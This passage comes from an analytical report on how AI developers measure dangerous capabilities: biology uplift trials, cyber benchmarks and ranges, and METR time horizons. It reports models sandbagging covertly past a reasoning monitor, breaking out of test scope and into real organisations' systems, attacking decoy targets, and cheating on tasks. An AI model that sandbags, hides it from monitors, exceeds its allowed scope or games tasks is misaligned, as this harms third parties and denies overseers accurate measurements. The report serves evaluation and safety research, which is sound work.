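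Groups of eight to ten people were enough to show that Opus 4 helped with planning, because Anthropic graded each plan on a scale, which gives more information per person than a pass or fail, and because the gap between the groups was large. The groups were too small to measure the uplift precisely.

### Why paper and laboratory disagree

Model quality can't explain much of the disagreement, since Claude Opus 4 was one of the models the laboratory participants could use. The figures also don't strictly contradict each other. The laboratory interval extends to 2.62, just above the 2.53 that Anthropic measured in its written exercise, although Anthropic's ratio compares scores while the laboratory ratio compares how many people finished.

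The choice of measure probably matters a great deal. Getting most of the steps right earns a planner most of the marks but may leave a laboratory worker with nothing. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step results, which come closer to giving partial marks, also look better for the models than their main result.

Some of the necessary knowledge is also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean.

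Novices may also struggle to tell good advice from bad. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner than those without, but they were no more likely to request the right materials. Experts wrote the virology questions in technical language, and an expert could ask a follow-up question or spot a bad answer. A model's score on those questions may therefore overstate how much it would help a beginner.

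The participants may have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. Zhang found that models often did better alone, which suggests that people miss much of the help models can give. But participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so extra practice might not have helped.

These explanations have different implications for safety. If text can't teach manual skill, written tests will keep overstating the danger until models can guide manual work by some means other than text. If novices are just bad at using models, the laboratory result understates the danger from someone who is good at it, and better interfaces could quickly remove the barrier for novices. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

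Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check how well uplift on safe stand-in tasks predicts uplift on the target tasks. They suggest accepting a stand-in if the correlation is at least 0.25. This threshold seems too lenient for decisions about weapons, because a stand-in with a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target task.

### The 2026 system cards

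Anthropic's biology tests now focus more on experts than on novices. The company treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies the corresponding safeguards. It is still unclear whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, still lists two uplift trials among Anthropic's evaluations. In the trial on virology protocols, participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help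 well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

In September, Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 means insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. The scale includes a comparison with ordinary tools, which red-team reports usually lack, but the comparison relies on each expert's estimate, and the chemists' estimates were far apart.

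Anthropic also put five biologists with doctorates in teams with people skilled in using language models, and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a crop's defence against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is good evidence that the model narrows the gap between a capable biologist and a specialist. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it.

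Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar results from a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November, in which 27 of 32 participants across two scenarios said their task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work unaided, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

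Such opinions are a poor substitute for a control group. In the laboratory trial, participants without models became more convinced over six weeks that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that it was helping. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have changed it.

OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, as High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for the High and Critical levels, plus some exploratory ones. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the descriptions of three new tests, all of which measure the model working alone. In one, which uses 21 unpublished results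 from seven academics, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The other two cover inventing methods in computational biology and running a simulated laboratory.

Using unpublished results is a good way to avoid a problem Anthropic had with Opus 4, when models scored well on some computational tasks by finding the answers in the scientific literature. But 21 results are very few, and none of the three tests shows what a person could do with the model's help.

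OpenAI also had SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra independently. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That schedule was too short for an eight-week laboratory trial.

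Vaccaro and colleagues propose to avoid the delay by predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using past trials to estimate the relationship. But their review found only nine studies, which used different tasks and measures and mostly had small samples. Estimating that relationship with confidence will take many more trials like Hong and colleagues'.

### What product testers could bring

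Very little of a product red team's subject knowledge would help with these evaluations. Even Anthropic, with years of practice, brought in Deloitte, SecureBio, Signature Science and the technology company Faculty for the biology tests on Opus 4. It left nuclear risks to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company. Judging a model's answers also takes subject knowledge. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that it presented guesses as real figures and made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

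Experience of managing outside experts is more useful. To write a grading rubric for a biology plan, someone has to keep asking the specialist what separates a 2 from a 3, as with Microsoft's guidelines on distressed users. Product teams are also used to storing disturbing material and limiting who sees it. They would need stricter habits for biology, because a correct answer can be dangerous to the public as well as unpleasant for the grader. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security decide whether they could publish.

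Jailbreaking experience is of almost no help in designing a trial, and some of its habits would damage one. A good jailbreaker changes tactics after every failure and stops at the first success, but an experimenter has to fix the main measure beforehand and count every participant, including the 25 who dropped out of the laboratory trial or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues registered their design in advance. Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed the groups together, so the people judging the samples didn't know who had used a model. When the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the work had finished, they still didn't know which group would benefit. A trial also needs ethics approval, informed consent and safety training, none of which a red team needs to attack a chatbot.

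Microsoft's bias test is closer to a study of what people can do with a model's help, because it used repeated sampling and hand-labelled pictures. The testers had to define what they were counting and accept whatever total came out. Someone who has done that understands why one striking result proves little. They would still have to learn about random assignment, and about participants who get tired, improve with practice or talk to one another.

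Skilled prompters do have one natural role in these evaluations. Anthropic's crop-defence exercise paired each biologist with someone whose job was to get the most out of the model, and even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused a request or underperformed. A product red-teamer could probably do that job with little retraining, as long as they were still paired with a biologist.

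## Cyber evaluations: a Microsoft model beside the frontier laboratories' tests

A product red team depends on outside specialists for biology tests, but Microsoft's AI Red Team began in cybersecurity. On 27 July 2026, Microsoft released MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model for finding and fixing security flaws. The red team assessed its capabilities, whereas MAI-Thinking-1 had come out the month before without a capability evaluation.

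Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 5 billion active parameters, a seventh as many as MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft made it by fine-tuning a coding model to work inside MDASH, a system that searches large bodies of code for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and helps patch them. MDASH divides the work among more than 100 AI agents running on several models. Only Microsoft-approved customers can use the model, and only within MDASH.

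Microsoft restricts access because a tool that finds flaws for defenders could also find them for criminals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls cybersecurity uses of language models inherently dual-use for this reason. Testers therefore have to check both whether such a model does its job and what it would do for an attacker.

### The four-part assessment

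The red team started work once Microsoft had finished training the model. In the first part, it ran benchmarks in four areas that Microsoft regards as leading indicators of cyber capability: generating malware, discovering vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, developing exploits (working means of using a vulnerability) from start to finish, and completing long tasks that need many steps of planning. The team ran these tests on a network isolated from the public internet and Microsoft's live systems.

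In the second part, an autonomous system built on PyRIT attacked the model's safeguards. It drew on more than a million multi-turn jailbreak conversations. Microsoft doesn't publish a success rate. This part is closest to the team's usual work, and it mostly tests whether the model will give restricted help, not how good that help would be.

Microsoft's security experts carried out the third part by hand. They tried to elicit the model's abilities in autonomy, tool use and long-horizon reasoning, and explored how these might apply to cyber operations. They also tested the model alongside people in realistic security work to see whether several modest outputs could combine into something more serious, which a benchmark of separate tasks would miss. Microsoft has not published these results either, although they would probably be the most useful for a decision about a capability threshold.

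For the fourth part, Microsoft brought in an unnamed independent assessor, which reported no "critical-severity findings". In vulnerability reports, that phrase describes how bad a flaw is, and it's easy to confuse with the Critical level in Microsoft's capability policy. A model could have no critical-severity flaws and still be highly capable of carrying out cyberattacks.

Microsoft does publish scores on several outside benchmarks, where 1 is presumably a perfect score:

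| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting real flaws in web applications | 0.314 |
| CyberSecEval4 | Threat intelligence | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval4 | Malware analysis | 0.33 |
| CRSBench | The full process of automated security work | 0.651 |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits for the kernel, ordinary programs and browsers | 0 on all three |

This is far more than Microsoft AI published about the dangerous capabilities of MAI-Thinking-1. But the card doesn't place the model at any of the four risk levels in Microsoft's framework, so outsiders can't tell what the company concluded from its tests.

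### A score of 96% and a score of zero

The scores of zero look odd beside the CyberGym result, Microsoft's main advertisement for the model. CyberGym is a benchmark of about 1,500 vulnerability tasks drawn from 188 software projects, and MDASH had scored 88.4% on it. After Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the score rose to 95.95% and the failure rate fell by about two-thirds.

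Part of the explanation is that the two benchmarks test different stages of an attack. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes four levels: finding a vulnerability, reproducing it by triggering it, exploiting it to run unauthorised code, and achieving an attacker's goal, such as stealing data. According to *CyberGym*, a summary of the CyberGym benchmark, the model gets a general description of a known weakness and has to reproduce it. ExploitGym covers roughly the next stage. It gives the model an input that already triggers the flaw, which the model has to turn into a working exploit.

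The scores also come from different systems. Microsoft tested the model alone on ExploitGym, using a lightweight terminal harness (simple software that lets the model type commands). The CyberGym score is for the whole MDASH system. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) say in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that MDASH still sends the hardest 10% of tasks to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. Without a CyberGym score for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone, readers can't tell how much of the 96% to credit to it. Microsoft could find out by replacing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with another small model and rerunning the benchmark.

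The 96% also depends on a generous scoring rule, which counts any input that crashes the program, even through a flaw unrelated to the task. The score falls to 90.4% if at least one of the system's attempts must trigger a known flaw from the benchmark, and to 86.3% if the system must choose a single attempt to submit. Suleyman and Gallot's chart compares the 96% with scores of 83.2% to 85.6% for four rival models. If the rivals' scores follow the strictest rule, the lead shrinks to less than one percentage point, or about ten tasks, which could easily be chance.

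A defender may not mind the generous rule, since an unexpected crash is still worth fixing, but an evaluator has to apply one rule consistently. The evaluator also has to decide whether to test the model or the whole system, and that depends on the attacker. An approved customer who turned to crime would have MDASH, with GPT-5.4 available for the difficult parts. Someone who stole the model would have to supply other software, but could choose something better than a simple terminal harness. Microsoft acknowledges that the model may score higher on these benchmarks inside MDASH. An ExploitGym score for the whole system would be useful, because that is what customers use.

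### Refusal or inability

Microsoft ran the outside benchmarks on the release version of the model, which includes its safety training. It had trained the model to do defensive work such as patching, not to do offensive work such as deploying malware, and to be cautious with ambiguous or potentially harmful requests. ExploitGym's tasks require exploits, so some of the failures may have been refusals.

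Other researchers remove this obstacle before they test. In the main experiments of *ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, researchers disabled the safeguards because they wanted to measure the limits of what models could do. ThreatCluster's *AI Agents Successfully Exploit Real-World Vulnerabilities in ExploitGym Benchmark* gives the main results for two models, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score for OpenAI's newer one:

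| Model | ExploitGym score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 0% | Release version with safety training, simple terminal harness |
| GPT-5.5 | 13% (120 of 898) | Safeguards disabled |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17% (157 of 898) | Safeguards disabled |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | Later version of the benchmark, with 869 challenges and no internet access |

Could refusals alone explain Microsoft's zero? If the red team or the developers ran all 869 challenges once, the rule of three puts the model's true success rate under those conditions below about 0.35%. Suppose that the model was really as able as GPT-5.5, which solved 13.4%, and that it refused a share r of the challenges regardless of difficulty. Then:

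(1 − r) × 0.134 < 0.0035, so r > 0.97

For refusals alone to explain its low score, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash would have had to refuse at least 97% of the challenges. A well-trained model might do that, but this one scored 0.314 on CVE-Bench, which also asks for exploits. If that score is the share of tasks it completed, it can't have refused more than about 69% of them. CVE-Bench is so easy for OpenAI's newer models that the company has retired it. Most likely, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is poor at writing difficult exploits, which would be no surprise in such a small model. Microsoft could have settled the question by publishing the number of refusals.

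The number of refusals can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, on which experts' consensus answers score 80%. Astra scored 63%, apparently well below the experts, but it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%, which implies that 16 of the 60 answers changed from wrong to right.

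Counting every refusal as a success gives a cautious upper bound. SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, excludes refused questions instead. For the 60 questions, this would give 38 correct out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put Astra above the experts, but their results can differ widely if a model refuses nearly everything. A model that refused all of ExploitGym would score 100% by OpenAI's method and have no score by SecureBio's. Evaluators would then need a helpful-only version of the model.

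Removing refusals doesn't always raise the score. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks models to predict how changes to a human protein affect its function. The ordinary Astra scored 0.40 on it, and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On another test, which uses measurements of how bat coronaviruses enter cells, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45. Refusals evidently weren't what limited the ordinary version's scores on these tests. Safety training affects scores most when the task looks like misuse, as nearly every exploit-writing task does.

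System-level safeguards can distort a score even more than training does. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable, the version open to everyone, has strong cyber and biology safeguards. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when these safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An exploit benchmark run on Fable 5.2 would therefore measure Opus 4.8 for much of the test.

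Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can also lower a score. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide the sandbagging, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform covertly. Astra was following instructions, and nothing suggests that Microsoft's much smaller model underperformed deliberately, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety if a model is able to sandbag.

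A positive control would make Microsoft's score of zero more convincing. Microsoft could run GPT-5.5, with safeguards disabled, in the same terminal harness. If GPT-5.5 solved about its usual 13%, readers would know the harness was good enough. If GPT-5.5 also scored zero, the problem would be the harness.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests individual skills with capture-the-flag tasks. Evaluators hide a piece of data, the flag, on a practice system, and a model can retrieve it only by getting past the system's security. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

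The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in a later comparison the Institute measured 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error. On ExploitGym, however, Mythos Preview solved 157 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 120, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes such disagreements partly to benchmarks that both models had nearly mastered, which left little room for the better model to score higher. OpenAI has since retired its own capture-the-flag tests.

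Capture-the-flag tasks also don't test whether a model can combine skills. To test this, the UK AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

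Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they measure its reliability poorly. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for six successes in ten attempts, and about 7% to 65% for three. If the next model completes Cooling Tower five times in ten, the Institute won't know from that result alone whether it is any better.

The ranges are also easier than most real targets. They are small, and the model starts with access to the network. The Decoder reports that they had no active defenders or security tools, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. The Institute plans to add monitoring and live responses to intrusions. Microsoft's product testers could help a great deal with that, because their company has a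 large defensive operation.

### Known flaws and new ones

A third kind of test uses real software, which is more realistic, but the model may have read about a published flaw during training. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, models look for 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them in November 2026, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic disabled the safeguards on Opus 5.5 for the comparison, which Microsoft did not do for its own model. With so many vulnerabilities, the gap is much too large to be chance, though memory could have contributed to both scores.

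ExploitBench, an academic benchmark, contains 41 published flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's model Astra got a perfect score, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But on one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI then built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

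Astra scored 39% on the new set, and noze takes the drop from 100% as a measure of how much the recent flaws matter. That comparison may exaggerate the drop, because the two scores probably follow different rules. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. The 39% can't be a simple count of flaws, since each of the 20 would be worth 5%, so it's presumably an average over attempts. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be:

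1 − (1 − 0.39)^5 ≈ 0.92

In practice, some flaws are harder than others, so the true best-of-five score is probably lower than 92%. But memory may explain much less of the drop than it appears to from the two published numbers. During the test on the new set, Astra also found and used two zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported before, so it can't have remembered them from a published account.

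OpenAI's strongest evidence came from a deliberate search for zero-days. Under its policy, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit them in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a general instruction. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

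After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the browser's protections. The experts then noticed that the tested version lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn new flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

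Irregular, an outside company, got somewhat different results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra's average success rate on simulated operations with several stages was 59%, up from Sol's 27%. Each success cost about a third as much as before, which matters if an attacker plans to hit thousands of targets. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

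Seven failures rule out very little, since the 95% upper bound on Astra's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%, by the method used earlier for 50 clean trials. Irregular's difficulty ratings weren't entirely reliable either, since Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard but only 30% of those rated medium. Irregular also tested without internet access, while OpenAI let Astra use the web and worked on two targets for many hours. These differences could account for much of the disagreement about hardened systems. Two targets aren't obviously "many", but OpenAI had direct evidence of the outcome its threshold describes, so it was right to treat Astra as Critical.

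Frontier laboratories run such tests on general models as well as specialised ones. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and attributes its cyber skills to general improvement. It still ran five cyber evaluations on the model, and the UK AI Security Institute tested it on cyber ranges. Microsoft has good reason to test a model it built for security work, but if it tested only such models, it could miss dangerous cyber skills developing in its general ones.

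### When a test escapes

A cyber evaluation can cause the harm it is supposed to measure. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The Institute no longer allows internet access by default.

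Accidents have happened even when evaluators meant to keep a model offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and later scanned 481 million for others. OpenAI acknowledges that, in a separate incident, agents working on ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems.

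Such behaviour also spoils the measurement, because a model that steals a flag from the computers running the test hasn't shown that it can exploit the assigned vulnerability. ExploitGym now runs offline, and a second AI checks that each successful attempt used the assigned vulnerability. OpenAI also built decoy versions of the hardest tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

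Microsoft's isolated network was a sensible precaution, and building one is ordinary work for a security department. But isolation may lower a model's score, because the model can't look things up as a real attacker could. OpenAI accepted the risk of giving Astra web access in its longest tests and had experts watch it. A company could also supply an offline copy of the technical documents an attacker would probably consult.

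### What security testers can reuse

More should carry over from product red-teaming to capability evaluation in cybersecurity than in any other field. Microsoft already employed the experts it needed, whereas even Anthropic had to hire consultants for its biology tests. OpenAI's experts used knowledge that a product security tester would have when they realised that the target browser lacked some of its usual defences. Without that knowledge, OpenAI might have reported a success against a weaker target than it intended.

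MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, is also useful. Microsoft's testers already label their findings with it, and an evaluator could label the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated network in the same way to see at which stage each model tends to fail. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is less relevant because it covers attacks on AI systems, and here the AI is the attacker.

Computers can also check most of the outcomes. A flag is either correct or not, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful. ExploitBench also gives partial credit automatically, using 16 signs of progress towards a working exploit. But automatic checks can be unreliable. When OpenAI ran SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, it found that the public grader couldn't accurately confirm whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI improved the grader with an AI agent that examines the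 model's work, which brings back some of the doubts about AI judges. Still, an engineer can confirm a result by rerunning the exploit in an afternoon, while a biologist might need weeks in a laboratory to confirm one.

A single success is also stronger evidence of a dangerous ability in cybersecurity than in biology. Breaking into an up-to-date browser without help directly shows that a model has the ability, whereas nobody knows whether a model's convincing plan for a biological weapon would work. A product red team's habit of looking for one clear failure is therefore useful for showing that a model has crossed a threshold, but less useful for ruling out an ability, which was the task with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

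Testers must also get used to testing a model's skill instead of a product's security. Microsoft's red team used its own skill to find the outdated FFmpeg component in a video application. A capability evaluator would give a model the same application and see whether the model found the flaw. The evaluator needs to know about the flaw to judge the result but must not give the model any hints, which may be hard for people who instinctively suggest the next step when an attack stalls. A tester can also be good at finding flaws in AI products without knowing how many attempts to allow a model, when to stop, or how to tell whether the model worked out an answer or remembered it.

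The biggest gap is that nearly all these tests measure a model working alone. That fits OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers attacks without human help. Microsoft's levels mostly concern uplift, which an ExploitGym score can't show. The realistic scenarios in the third part of Microsoft's assessment included people, but Microsoft doesn't mention a comparison group working without the model.

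A proper trial would be easier to run in cybersecurity than in biology. Volunteers could legally attack a practice network, with or without a model's help, and a computer could score them. Detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20% would again take about 200 people in each group. If each spent 20 hours on the network, the trial would need 8,000 volunteer hours, compared with more than 62,000 for a laboratory trial of the same size.

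## Autonomy evaluations: measuring how long a task a model can finish

In an autonomy evaluation, researchers measure how much work a model can finish without human help, whether or not the work is an attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

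### From tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run about 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer scores every task.

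The researchers then timed professionals who had about five years' experience on average and generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one slow worker affects less than they would an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no human times for them.

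Next, Kwa and colleagues ran each model as an agent about eight times per task, using software that lets it call tools and work through many steps. METR now does six runs per task, or about 1,000 in total for each model. Before those runs, it adjusts the agent software on a separate, smaller set of tasks, a step called elicitation. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to the successes and failures:

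P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, the difference in the brackets is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When t equals h, the difference is zero, so P is one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.7. A one-hour task is two doublings short of the horizon, so:

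P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7 × 2)) ≈ 0.80

| Task length for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is about one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For an employer who needed 99% reliability, the same curve would give a horizon of about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

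A model's success rate averages 50% on tasks at its horizon, but its chance of finishing any particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Retrying would help someone misuse GPT-5 for work of that length only on the remaining third.

### From two seconds to half a day and beyond

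In the original 2025 study, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while its o3 had one of 110 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Extrapolating this trend, Kwa and colleagues estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later o1 did this in 2 of 32 failures, though it abandoned the task too early in 16.

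Progress since then appears to have been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

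The time horizon rose from 110 minutes for o3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in roughly ten months, which is about 2.7 doublings, or one every 3.7 months or so. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be about six and a half months at the low end, close to the old trend, and less than two months at the high end. METR had also enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements.

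In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on work that takes judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

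### Long tasks and human times

METR warned in May that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, so a single task can move the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. Sixteen hours is two working days, and Microsoft's framework rates a model's autonomy as high only once it can do several days' general work (or nearly all coding at expert level). METR therefore had too few long tasks at about the point where an evaluator would most need them.

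Adding long tasks takes a lot of skilled work because people have to do them too. On the longer tasks in the 2025 study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. At that success rate, and if failed attempts take just as long, getting three successful times for each of 20 new 40-hour tasks would take about 4,700 hours, nearly twice the total for the original study. *BRIDGE* (2026) objects that the method ties each benchmark to its own study of people, and explores predicting human times from models' performance instead. That would require much less human work, but evaluators would still need some new human times to check the predictions, especially for tasks longer than any in the data.

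The human times that METR does have are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that the standard analysis treats them as exact and ignores people who failed. Including failed attempts makes tasks look harder and raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because the same error affects all the models. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon, but a company deciding about a threshold needs to know the horizon of one model.

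Tenfold increases in the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, and a small improvement could greatly lengthen the horizon of a model in the 2-to-30-minute range.

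Cheating can matter more than any of these errors. In June 2026, METR said it couldn't produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Eleven hours is a reasonable measure of demonstrated ability, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. It may be too low as a cautious upper bound, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to finish the task honestly.

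### AI research as the task

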